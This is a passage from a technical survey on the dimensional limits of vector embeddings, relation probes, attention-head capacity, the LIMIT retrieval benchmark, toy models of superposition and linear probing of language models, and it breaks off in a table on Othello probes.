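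Without W, the inner product x·y is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a one-way relation such as "is the capital of". It can also need many dimensions to represent a symmetric relation. In a star graph, one central node connects to all the others, which have no connections among themselves. In *Sign Rank Limitations for Inner Product Graph Decoders*, Lee, Zhang and Kondor (2024) prove that a star with N nodes needs at least (N + 1)/2 dimensions if each node has one real vector and a connection means a positive inner product.

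The exact requirement is N − 1 dimensions. Suppose the outer nodes' vectors were linearly dependent. Then two sums of them, with positive weights and no node in common, would equal the same vector u (one sum may be empty). Since u·u would be a weighted sum of inner products between different outer nodes, none of which is positive, u would have to be zero. But every outer node has a positive inner product with the center, so u does too, which is a contradiction. The N − 1 vectors are therefore linearly independent and need at least N − 1 dimensions. That many is enough, because each outer node can have its own axis, with the center as the sum of their vectors.

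With separate vectors for the two roles, a star of any size needs only one dimension. The center is 1 in the first role and −1 in the second, and each outer node is −1 in the first and 1 in the second. The product is then 1 between the center and an outer node, and −1 between two outer nodes. A bilinear score with W = −1 gives the same results with one number per node, 1 for the center and −1 for the others. Lee and colleagues show that one complex number per node is also enough, because the product of two imaginary numbers can be negative.

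The need for many dimensions also depends on the threshold being zero. With a threshold of 2, plain inner products work in one dimension if the center is 3 and every outer node is 1, because the product of the center and an outer node is 3 and the product of two outer nodes is 1. Lee and colleagues propose a related remedy that gives each node its own cutoff for how small the angle to a connected node must be. Their result therefore shows a weakness of one common design and does not limit relation probes with a trained W.

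A fixed displacement is also less flexible than a bilinear score. It predicts that y is related to x when y lies close enough to x + b. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta prove that this can represent any relation without cycles but cannot represent a cycle of three or more items, such as "is followed by" for the months. The step from January to February must have a positive inner product with b, because February follows January but January does not follow February. The same must hold for all twelve steps, which is impossible because they return to the start and so add up to zero. A bilinear score needs only two dimensions to represent this cycle. We can place the months evenly around a unit circle and use a W that turns the second month's vector back by 30 degrees. Correct pairs then score 1 and all others at most 0.87.

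### How many relations one set of vectors supports

A trained network has to use the same activation vectors for many relations, but each relation can have its own W. If the item vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as items, every relation has a W that fits it.

For larger sets, Cover's formula gives an upper limit. A relation labels n² ordered pairs, and a bilinear score is a linear probe on d² products, so it can fit at most as many relations as there are separable labelings of n² points in d² dimensions. This limit is half of all relations when n² = 2d², or n = √2·d, which is about 5,793 items for d = 4,096. Because there are so many pairs, the limit drops sharply around that point, from nearly all relations at 5,780 items to fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ at 5,800.

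The product vectors are not in general position, so the real share could fall below one half with fewer items than the formula predicts. Even a small share can be a huge number of relations. For 100,000 items, the formula allows up to 2 to the power 179 million relations, out of 2 to the power 10 billion. Relations that people have words for are also far from random. Given suitable vectors, a bilinear score can separate several of the examples above for any number of items.

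Choosing the vectors freely helps much less when many relations share them. A single random relation on n items might be separable in roughly n/16 dimensions if the vectors are chosen for it. But each additional relation adds n² entries to fit and only d² weights, those of its own W, to fit them with. By Warren's theorem, almost no collection of 30 or more relations with random entries is separable on more than 3d items, however the vectors are chosen. For d = 4,096, that is about 12,300 items, roughly twice the limit for fixed vectors.

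### Attention heads

An attention head's W has low rank because the head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to turn the two tokens' vectors into shorter ones, then takes their inner product. If the shorter vectors have 128 coordinates, the head's scores cannot separate a relation whose sign rank is more than 129. The limit is 129 rather than 128 because a threshold can save one dimension. This rules out most random relations on more than about 2,100 items, but "greater than" and "is the same item as" need only two or three dimensions.

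Those low numbers assume vectors arranged to suit the relation. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how much a layer of heads needs when the item vectors are fixed in advance. The layer has to identify every related pair among any items in its input. Its total key dimension is the number of heads multiplied by the number of key coordinates in each. To handle every possible relation with E related pairs among n items, this total must be at least of order

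(E/d) × log(n²/E).

The simplest proof counts bits. Each key dimension adds 2d weights, d in the query matrices and d in the key matrices. If every weight has a fixed number of bits, the weights must have at least as many possible settings as there are relations with E pairs. For example, with 50,000 items, 50,000 related pairs and d = 4,096, specifying the pairs takes about 853,000 bits. Each key dimension has 131,072 bits if weights are 16-bit, so the network needs at least 7 key dimensions in total. It probably can't use every bit this efficiently, so it should need more in practice. Adler proves a bound of the same order for weights of unlimited precision, if the margin is fixed and the weights and vectors have limited size.

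When each item has exactly one partner, Adler's bound is of order (n/d)·log n, although the table's sign rank is only 3. These results are compatible because for sign rank we can place the items along a curve that suits the pairing, whereas Adler's bound applies when the same item vectors must work for every possible pairing.

Adler also gives a construction of this size for random item vectors:

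1. Give every item a signature, a random list of +1s and −1s whose length is a multiple of log n.
2. Divide the items among n/d heads, so that each head is responsible for d of them.
3. Choose each head's weights so that an item's query is approximately its partner's signature, and the partner's key is approximately the same signature.
4. Declare a pair related if the highest score from any head exceeds half the length of a signature.

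The score for matching signatures is their full length, while different signatures are nearly orthogonal, like the random directions in the previous section.

Several small heads need fewer total dimensions than one large head in this construction, even though each item has only one partner. When there are more items than dimensions, the items' vectors overlap, so a query also contains faint traces of other partners' signatures. This interference grows with the number of partners a head covers. With a single head, the construction needs on the order of (n/d)²·log n dimensions, which is larger by a factor of n/d, though this doesn't rule out a better single-head design. The small heads must be combined with a nonlinear step, such as taking the highest score, because adding their scores is equivalent to using one large head. With softmax, the function that attention normally uses to turn scores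 into proportions, Adler's construction needs another factor of log n.

In Adler's experiments with 64 to 512 items and vectors of 16 to 64 dimensions, the smallest total key dimension that recovered the pairs almost perfectly closely followed 1.19 × (n log n)/d. Using several heads also helped in a complete transformer layer trained to pair 6,144 tokens using fixed token vectors from GPT-2. With a total key dimension of 512, layers with several heads came close to perfect accuracy, while single-head layers either failed completely or stopped at about 81%. Since a wider single head has the same number of query and key weights, the difference must come from how the layer divides them or how easily it trains.

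### Exact truth values

All the figures so far require only that a score fall on the correct side of a threshold. A stricter requirement is that the score equal 1 when the relation holds and 0 when it does not. Quigley (2026) studies this requirement in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* because logical operations such as "and" and "not" can then act on the scores without thresholding them first.

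For exact scores, XWXᵀ has to equal the table of ones and zeros, so d must be at least the table's ordinary rank. The table for "is the same item as" has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is n and exact scores require as many dimensions as there are items. Quigley shows that "greater than" also requires n dimensions. Its table has rank n − 1, but its rows and columns together span all n dimensions, and each item's single vector has to produce both its row and its column. The following table compares the two requirements for relations on at least four items.

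| Relation | Correct signs | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than | 2 | n |
| Is the same item as | 3 | n |
| Has the same nationality as (c countries, at least four) | 3 | c |

Allowing small errors considerably reduces the number of dimensions needed. By the formula in the previous section, random directions and plain inner products can represent "is the same item as" for a million items to within 0.1 in about 6,400 dimensions. About 400 dimensions are enough to represent it to within 0.4, which still lets a threshold at one half distinguish identical items from different ones.

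Signs are also not enough when the probabilities matter. Badreddine and colleagues show that if a system must give every correct object the same probability and every incorrect object the same lower one, its dimension must be at least the ordinary rank of the table minus one. A system can therefore have enough dimensions to rank all the correct answers first but too few to give them equal probabilities.

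Quigley also tested exact readout of concepts on 300-dimensional word vectors from GloVe and word2vec, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. One test used 76 properties of about 530 everyday things, and another used categories of several thousand nouns from WordNet. Most of the concepts were linearly separable, but a linear function with a constant term could not exactly reproduce the truth values of any of them. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant, the median error ranged from 0.51 to 0.89.

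The separability result means little for the everyday things, because probes with thresholds in 300 dimensions can fit about 99.9% of all labelings of 530 points in general position. Better evidence comes from words outside the probes' training data. For a typical concept, the probes ranked a random one of these words with the property above one without it about 95% of the time.

The failure to read exact values is not due to a lack of dimensions. The truth tables had ranks between 77 and 166, well below 300. When Quigley trained vectors to meet the exact condition, they met it to numerical precision at every tested number of dimensions that the theory allows. At 300 dimensions, vectors that met the condition kept 98–99% of the original vectors' variance for the everyday things and 80–83% for the WordNet nouns.

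## Experiments that try to reach the bounds

The bounds apply to the best possible vectors. Training finds vectors by gradient descent, which changes each number in small steps that reduce a loss, a measure of error. Experiments on search systems and small artificial networks show how far the trained vectors fall short of the best possible ones.

### Vectors optimized directly

Weller and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust every query and document vector directly, with no network computing them from text, a setup they call free embeddings. They included one query for each pair of documents, and both documents in the pair had to score higher than all the others. For each number of dimensions they tested, they added documents one at a time until the optimizer could no longer solve every query.

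| Dimensions | Number of documents at which the optimizer failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

In 12 dimensions, the optimizer solved all 1,035 pairs of 46 documents. The number of documents n at which it fails closely follows a cubic curve in the dimension d, n = −10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³. Extended to larger dimensions, the curve gives about 4 million documents for d = 1,024 and 250 million for d = 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings in use cannot represent every pair of documents on the web. The extrapolation reaches about 90 times the largest dimension they tested.

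The curve is also not a limit set by geometry. Five dimensions are enough for all pairs of any number of documents, by the 2k + 1 theorem, and four are enough if each query only has to rank its two documents first. An arrangement in four dimensions places document j at the angle t = 2πj/n and gives it the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2, which has length one. For a pair of documents at angles a and b, consider the function

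−(1 − cos(t − a)) × (1 − cos(t − b)).

It is zero at the two documents and negative at all the others. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates. Those weights form a query vector that ranks the two documents above all the others.

With ten documents and query vectors of length one, both relevant documents outscore every other document by at least 0.015. Ordinary computer arithmetic can easily resolve a gap of that size, yet the optimizer failed on ten documents in four dimensions. With n documents, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n⁴, reaching 0.00003 for 46 documents. The experiment therefore measures both how many pairs the space can hold and how well the optimizer works when gaps are small.

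### Two loss functions

The choice of loss accounts for much of the difference. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a common loss for training search models. It converts a query's scores into shares that add up to one and rewards large shares for the relevant documents. The form that Bangachev and colleagues analyze has a separate term for each relevant document, equal to the negative logarithm of its share. Two relevant documents then compete, because they cannot both have more than half.

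Suppose a query's relevant documents score 0.6 and 0.5, and no other document scores above 0.2. The ranking is correct, but if training multiplies all scores by 100 to sharpen the distinction, the second relevant document's share falls to about 0.00005 and its term in the loss rises to 10. The loss penalizes a correct ranking for a harmless difference between two relevant documents. The formula that Weller and colleagues print adds the relevant documents' shares before taking the logarithm. The relevant documents then no longer compete with each other, but the loss is close to zero even if one has nearly the whole share and the other has almost none.

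The sigmoid loss instead treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, with one threshold for all pairs. In the example, with a threshold of 0.35 and the same multiplier of 100, every term in the loss is below one millionth. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below ln 2, every document is on the correct side of the threshold. As the multiplier grows, the loss increasingly favors arrangements with wide margins.

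A repeat of the free-embedding experiment tested both InfoNCE and the sigmoid loss, using 20 to 240 documents, 5 to 30 dimensions and 100,000 training steps. InfoNCE again needed more dimensions as the number of documents grew. The sigmoid loss succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. It also produced wider margins than InfoNCE in the three cases compared, which used 6, 18 and 30 dimensions. The results were similar for sets of three documents.

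Most of the growth in the cubic curve therefore comes from the training method. A different loss solves the same task in far fewer dimensions, which undermines the argument that no real search model can do what free embeddings cannot. Search models should not necessarily switch losses, however. Weller and colleagues report that developers of text-only models almost never use the sigmoid loss because it performs worse, and Bangachev and colleagues accept that InfoNCE may have advantages on real data.

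### Trained search models on LIMIT

A trained search model has to compute its vectors from text, including for queries it has never seen. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset to test such models on many combinations of documents while keeping the language simple. Each document lists things a fictional person likes, and each query asks who likes one thing. Each query has exactly two correct answers.

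The 1,000 queries in LIMIT cover nearly all the 1,035 pairs of 46 people. The full dataset adds 49,954 other people who are not correct answers to any query, while a small version has only the 46. Each query shares one of its two relevant documents with about 85 other queries, whereas in most search benchmarks few queries share relevant documents.

The standard measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among a model's top results. The table gives recall in percent for six models that represent each text as a single vector.

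| Model | Dimensions | Top 2 of 46 | Top 20 of 46 | Top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 97.7 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4 | 90.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 33.7 | 87.9 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4,096 | 19.0 | 73.8 | 4.8 |
| Arctic Embed | 1,024 | 19.4 | 76.0 | 3.3 |

Random guessing would score about 4%, 43% and 0.2% in the last three columns. All six models did better than chance, but none reached 20% on the full dataset. High scores on ordinary benchmarks did not predict high scores on LIMIT. Qwen3 had the highest score of the six on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tasks, but the second-lowest on LIMIT.

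Keeping only some of each vector's coordinates reduced recall. Promptriever's recall in the top 100 fell from 18.9% with all 4,096 dimensions to 5.4% with 512 and 0.1% with 32. Truncating vectors this way exaggerates the effect of dimension for models that were not trained for it. Dimension also cannot explain why recall ranged from 4.8% to 18.9% among the four models with 4,096 dimensions.

To check whether the models were simply unfamiliar with this kind of text, Weller and colleagues trained another embedding model on similar queries about different things. With 1,024 dimensions, its recall in the top ten rose from near zero to only 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries, its recall in the top two was 96.5% with 1,024 dimensions and 85.5% with 32. A text encoder that has seen the answers can therefore produce suitable vectors for most of these queries in 32 dimensions.

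Systems that do not compress each text into one vector did much better. On the full dataset, BM25, which matches keywords, had 93.6% recall in the top 100, and GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token and compares queries and documents token by token, had 54.8%. BM25's score on the small version fell by almost 90% when the documents used synonyms for the query words.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it all the queries and all 46 documents in one prompt. It could compare each query directly with the words of each document, so it did not have to summarize a document before knowing the query. This method is impractical for searching a large collection, but the result shows that the queries are easy.

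### Crowding, learning and geometry

Several papers in 2026 disputed that dimension was the main cause of the low scores on LIMIT. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them, one by Archish S and colleagues and one by Zihao Wang and colleagues. It says they attribute the difficulty to relevant documents "drowning" among irrelevant ones or to a general failure of learning.

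The LIMIT results contain evidence of crowding. The small and full versions have the same relevant documents, so the full version does not require any new pairs. Promptriever found 97.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results when it searched 46 documents, but only 18.9% in its top 100 when it searched 50,000, because the added documents pushed the relevant ones down the list. But crowding cannot be the only cause of its errors, because even with 46 documents, its top two results contained only 54.3% of the relevant ones.

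Wikum and colleagues tested the geometry more directly by keeping a model's document vectors fixed and testing how well the best possible query vectors could do. For each query, they subtracted the vector of every irrelevant document from that of every relevant one. A query vector ranks the relevant documents first exactly when its inner product with each of these differences is positive. Finding one is therefore a linear separation problem, which they solved with a support vector machine, a standard method for finding wide-margin boundaries. Because this method uses the relevance labels to find the query vector, it measures which rankings the document vectors allow, not whether a model can predict a suitable vector from the query.

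On LIMIT, it found a perfect query vector for every query, both with the vectors of DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions, and with those of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560. Wikum and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 700 of the queries and measured recall in the top two on the other 300.

| Model | Best possible on the 300 test queries | Training queries | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
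| DistilBERT | 100% | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | not measured | 100% | 99.8% |

The training queries involved all 46 relevant documents, so Qwen3 had seen every document it needed for the test. But it memorized the training answers without learning a rule that worked for new queries. GTE-ModernColBERT learned such a rule from the same queries, probably because it can match words directly.

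These results rule out dimension as the barrier for LIMIT, but they do not show that the query encoder alone is at fault. Random document vectors in 768 dimensions would also pass the geometric test, even though they contain no information about what each person likes, because they are nearly orthogonal and the sum of any two is a suitable query vector. A model may therefore fail because its document vectors have lost this information, because its query encoder cannot use it, or both.

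The gap between possible and actual recall also appeared on more realistic tasks. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, fine-tuned Qwen3 averaged 98.2% recall on training queries and 24.5% on new ones, although query vectors exist that would give over 95% recall on most of the benchmark's categories. These numbers depend on the training method. The datasets were often small, with 53 to 135 training queries per BRIGHT category, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that better query encoders may exist.

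Geometry did seem to matter on the TREC-COVID dataset, whose queries have an average of 494 relevant documents out of 171,332. The best query vectors the method found had 49% recall with DistilBERT's document vectors and 74% with Qwen3's. Both figures are lower bounds, because the method may have missed better vectors. But they fit the theory, in which the number of relevant documents matters much more than the size of the collection. Here k·ln(n/k) is about 2,900, more than either model's dimension.

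Weller and colleagues also acknowledge that the small version of LIMIT fits in 12 dimensions and that the models' failure on it suggests other weaknesses. They still regard dimension as a fundamental limit because, at a given margin, a large enough dataset of the same kind could require more dimensions than any fixed-size embedding has. The experiments are consistent with that claim, but they show that current models fail long before they reach such a limit.

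### A search task that is easy to represent and hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist yet be practically impossible for a large class of learning methods to find. In their construction, a query is a list of P yes-or-no keywords, and each of the n = 2ᵈ documents has a different d-bit code. A document's vector has +1 for each 0 in its code and −1 for each 1.

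A hidden rule turns each query into a code. Each bit of the code records whether the query contains an odd number of keywords from some secret subset, so adding or removing one keyword can change many bits. A document is relevant if its code differs from the query's in at most a fixed number of bits.

If the query encoder outputs the vector for the correct code, a document's score is d minus twice the number of bits in which its code differs from the correct one, so the relevant documents come first. A network with one hidden layer of about d × P neurons can compute this encoder, because a sum of ReLU functions can switch between +1 and −1 each time the number of keywords changes between even and odd.

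The difficulty lies in finding the secret subsets. The theorem applies to statistical-query learners, which never use individual examples and only receive averages over the training distribution, each accurate to within some tolerance τ. This class includes training by gradient descent under certain conditions on numerical precision and the number of examples per step. The proof has three steps:

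1. There is a family of 2^(P/3)/n possible rules in which any two give the same code for a random query only as often as chance, with probability 1/n.
2. For any average that the learner requests, at most (n − 1)/τ² of these rules would give an answer noticeably different from what completely random codes would give. An uninformative answer can therefore rule out only that many rules.
3. Any fixed way of answering queries does noticeably better than chance for only a few of the rules, so the learner has to rule out nearly all the others.

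For example, with 300 keywords and 1,024 documents, the family contains about 10²⁷ rules. If τ is 0.01, each average eliminates at most about 10 million of them. A learner that succeeds half the time would need around 6 × 10¹⁹ averages.

A learner that can inspect individual examples has a much easier task. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for each secret subset. With 600 examples, Gaussian elimination almost certainly solves these equations, and does so quickly. The theorem therefore describes a weakness of certain learning methods on an artificial task. It proves that easy geometry does not guarantee easy learning, but not that the queries in LIMIT, which name a single thing, are hard for this reason.

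### How performance changes with dimension

If dimension were the main limit on ordinary search, adding dimensions should keep improving results. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, tested this by training models from two families, BERT and Ettin, in 13 sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters. A final linear layer set the dimension of the vectors, which ranged from 32 to 28,672.

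They measured performance with contrastive entropy, the average negative logarithm of the share that a relevant passage receives when it competes with 256 random passages. Lower values are better. On test data similar to the training data, the results for each model closely followed a power law,

L(D) = A/D^α + δ,

where D is the dimension and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited dimensions. For a BERT model with 41 million parameters, the fitted curve on one set of web search queries has A = 158.77, α = 1.48 and δ = 0.341. It gives the following values.

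| Dimensions | Predicted contrastive entropy |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.462 |
| 512 | 0.357 |
| 4,096 | 0.342 |

Going from 128 to 512 dimensions removes about 0.105, while going from 512 to 4,096 removes only 0.015 more. The smallest BERT model has a δ of 0.953 on the same queries, so adding dimensions would never make it as good as the larger model is with 128. Killingback and colleagues suggest that a few hundred dimensions cover the common features of a task and that more dimensions help mainly with rare ones.

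The pattern was less regular on legal questions and on searches for scientific papers, which differed from the training data. Increasing the dimension usually still helped, but several BERT models became worse at finding papers. This may be because they learned to imitate another model's scores, and larger vectors let them imitate those scores too closely to generalize well.

These results agree with the finding that current models seldom run out of dimensions on ordinary queries. But they provide little evidence about combinations of documents, because the largest test set has only one or two labeled passages for each query, and ranking those above 256 random passages is much easier than finding them among millions. LIMIT tests retrieval of many overlapping pairs of documents, and some models' recall on it was still rising slowly at 3,000 or 4,000 dimensions.

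### When accuracy collapses

Under a power law, performance falls somewhat with each reduction in dimension. For some sets of relations, however, too few dimensions can reduce accuracy almost to chance. This can happen with triplets, which are statements that one item is closer to a second item than to a third. Many embedding models are trained on triplets.

Suppose there are p reference items and p pairs of other items. For each reference item and each pair, we toss a coin to decide which member the reference item should be closer to, which gives p² triplets. The points closer to one member of a pair than to the other lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them, so each pair acts as a concept and the triplets form a p-by-p table of signs.

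Every outcome of the coin tosses can be achieved in p − 1 dimensions. We can place the reference items there so that any labeling of them is separable, then put the two members of each pair at mirror-image points across the boundary for that labeling.

With far fewer dimensions, accuracy is barely better than guessing. By Warren's theorem, placements in p/1,000 dimensions can produce at most about 2 to the power 0.027p² different tables when p is large. Each of these matches at least 60% of the entries in only about 2 to the power −0.029p² of all possible tables. The share of tables that any placement can match this well is therefore at most the product of these two numbers, which approaches zero as p grows. For example, with a million reference items and a million pairs, 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly too few for 60% accuracy, while tossing a coin gives 50%.

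The same argument works for any accuracy above 50%, with a different constant in place of 1/1,000. A low dimension can therefore be insufficient even when some errors are allowed. However, the triplets in this example are random, while similarities between real items have patterns that a low-dimensional arrangement can represent.

### Toy models of superposition

Researchers can train small networks on artificial features to see which arrangement training produces. In the best-known experiments, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues in 2022, the basic network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector Wx, then approximates the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Because both steps use the same matrix W, each feature's representation vector is also its probe vector. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

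With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network stored only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon. A version of the network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

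The pentagon shows how ReLU removes interference. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length one and only one feature is active, with the value 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbors' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. With b equal to −0.31 for every feature, ReLU reduces the four wrong readings to zero and leaves 0.69 for the correct feature. But if two non-neighboring features both have the value 1, their readings are zero and the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.31, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if such combinations are rare.

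Directions spaced evenly around a circle can separate any number of features if only one is active at a time. With 100 features, though, the active feature's reading would be only 0.002 after subtracting the overlap between neighboring directions. Multiplying the readings by 500 would restore it to about 1, but would also multiply the errors whenever two features were active. The network has to reconstruct values with a small average error, which favors wider gaps between directions than separation alone requires.

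In larger versions, with hundreds of features and tens of dimensions, the directions often formed small groups with regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Regular shapes were more likely because the features in these experiments, unlike those in a language model, were mostly independent and equally important.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

The toy models store features and recover them. A harder task is to compute new features from existing ones with a limited number of neurons. In the pairwise-AND task, a network receives m yes-or-no features, few of them active at once, and must output a value near 1 for each pair whose members are both active and near 0 for every other pair.

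A linear probe can separate the case where both features are 1 from the other three, but producing the exact values 1 and 0 requires a nonlinear step, because any linear function of the two features is off by at least 1/4 in at least one case. A single neuron can compute these values exactly as ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1). With 10,000 features, using one neuron per pair would require 49,995,000 neurons.

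Sharing neurons reduces this number. Suppose each of 160,000 neurons is connected to a random one-fortieth of the features and outputs the number of its active features minus one, or zero if that is negative. About 100 neurons are connected to both members of any given pair, and the network's answer for that pair is the average of their outputs. With three features active in total, the answer is typically about 1.03 if both members of the pair are active, 0.05 if only one is, and 0.002 if neither is. The network uses about 300 times fewer neurons than there are pairs, but its answers contain these small errors.

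In 2025, Adam Newgas trained small networks on this task with too few neurons to give each pair its own. Training produced a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output, rather than a sparse design like the one above. The circuit's error falls gradually as the number of neurons increases. Newgas calculated that this solution is more efficient than the theoretical constructions when the features are not very sparse.

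In a simple example of a dense circuit, every neuron connects to every feature with a random weight of +1 or −1 and applies ReLU to the sum. Multiplying each neuron's output by its weights for features i and j, then averaging over all neurons, reads out the AND of the two features. If feature j is inactive, its weight is a random sign unrelated to the neuron's output, so the terms cancel on average. If i and j are both active, neurons with two positive weights have larger outputs than the others, and the average is positive.

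With three features active, including i and j, the expected average is 1/4, compared with 0 when i or j is inactive. With 10,000 neurons, the typical random error is about 0.012. This design needs one-sixteenth as many neurons as the sparse design because every neuron contributes to every pair, whereas in the sparse design only one in 1,600 contributes to a given pair. Its values are less exact. The average is 1/2 when only i and j are active and 1/4 when a third feature is also active, so no fixed scale makes both equal to 1, but a threshold of 1/8 gives the correct AND in both cases.

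## Linear probes for single concepts in trained language models

In a toy model, researchers choose the features and know their values for every input. Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their values, so researchers pick a concept, label some text for it and test whether a linear probe can predict the label from the model's activations. Surveys in 2025 and 2026 tested hundreds of concepts this way.

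### Setting up a probing experiment

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested 164 concepts like "this 'for' begins a loop" in Python code on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code. Such an experiment has five steps.

1. Collect inputs with and without the concept that are otherwise alike. Wilam's positive prompts contain a "for" loop. The negative prompts have the word "for" in a string, a comment or a name, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognizing the word.
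2. Choose a layer and a token. Wilam used the first token of each construct. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used the last piece of any word that the tokenizer splits, because earlier work suggests that the word's meaning is there. Researchers who report only the best layer should choose it without looking at the test data, since the highest of 30 test scores is partly luck.
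3. If the concept describes a whole passage, combine the vectors of its tokens into one, a step called pooling. Common choices are the average of all the vectors or just the last one.
4. Fit the probe with a penalty on large weights. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where the rows of X are activation vectors and each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
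5. Test the probe on new inputs that are not near copies of the training data. Wilam built the prompts for each construct from eight basic structures and held out whole structures for testing.

Near copies of training examples in a probe's test set are easy to miss. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes for WordNet categories, fitted to the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. The main experiment splits the tokens at random, so "dog" can be in the training set and "Dog" in the test set. A second version therefore keeps all forms of a word in the same set.

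*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts using AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups exactly. The best rule averaged 0.780 and using only the last token averaged 0.764, though the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113 for six concepts of medium difficulty. The method used to compute the concept's direction mattered more than the pooling rule, as two common methods differed by about 0.15.

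### Non-linear probes and untrained networks

High accuracy on new inputs shows that a probe has found a real pattern. Other comparisons help establish what the pattern is and whether the language model's training produced it.

A non-linear probe is usually a small network with one hidden layer. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, the probed layer contains the information in a form that is not linearly separable. If both fail, the probed layer may lack the information, or there may be too few examples to find it.

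Researchers also fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still passes on information about its input, and its non-linear steps can make some of that information easier for the probe to read. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies the classical theorem that, with enough random features, a linear readout can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input as closely as desired.

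In one simulation, two hidden numbers determined each input. Once an untrained network had about 100 output features, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. The networks differed in how well the hidden numbers linearly predicted the features. With 1,024 features, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's features, 78% in a trained network's and 99% in those of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

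Kutluozen and colleagues reserve the term "linear world model" for cases like the last one, where the chosen factors account for most of the variance. That standard is too strict for a single concept in a language model, because thousands of concepts cannot each account for most of the variance. The result for untrained networks applies more widely, since a large enough vector can make a concept readable without any learning.

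### Control tasks and selectivity

With randomly shuffled labels, Wilam's probes were right about half the time on new examples, as expected. This check can reveal a flaw in the test, but it does not measure how accurate the probe could be by memorizing individual words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a stricter comparison using control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, "dog" might always have label 7 and "run" label 2. Because the labels are random, grammatical rules can't help a probe predict them. But new sentences contain many of the same words, so a probe that has memorized the labels can do well on those sentences.

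Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and gets 60% on the control task, its selectivity is 35 points. A non-linear probe that gets 96% and 90% has a selectivity of only 6 points. The non-linear probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorizing words. Low selectivity does not prove that it did so.

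Hewitt and Liang also examined the errors of ten linear and ten non-linear probes for parts of speech. The non-linear probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often labeled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these probes detected "proper noun" and "plural" separately and combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. A more flexible probe can therefore compute a concept that the network does not represent.

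### Black or white, mine or yours

A network trained on the board game Othello shows how much separability can depend on a concept's definition. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

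Li and colleagues trained linear and non-linear probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The linear probes did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while the non-linear probes were almost perfectly accurate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this seemed to be evidence against the idea that networks represent features linearly.

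Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes worked. The table gives the percentage of tiles the probes got wrong, as a range across layers.

| Labels | Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
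|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | no usable figure | 0.4–9.1% |

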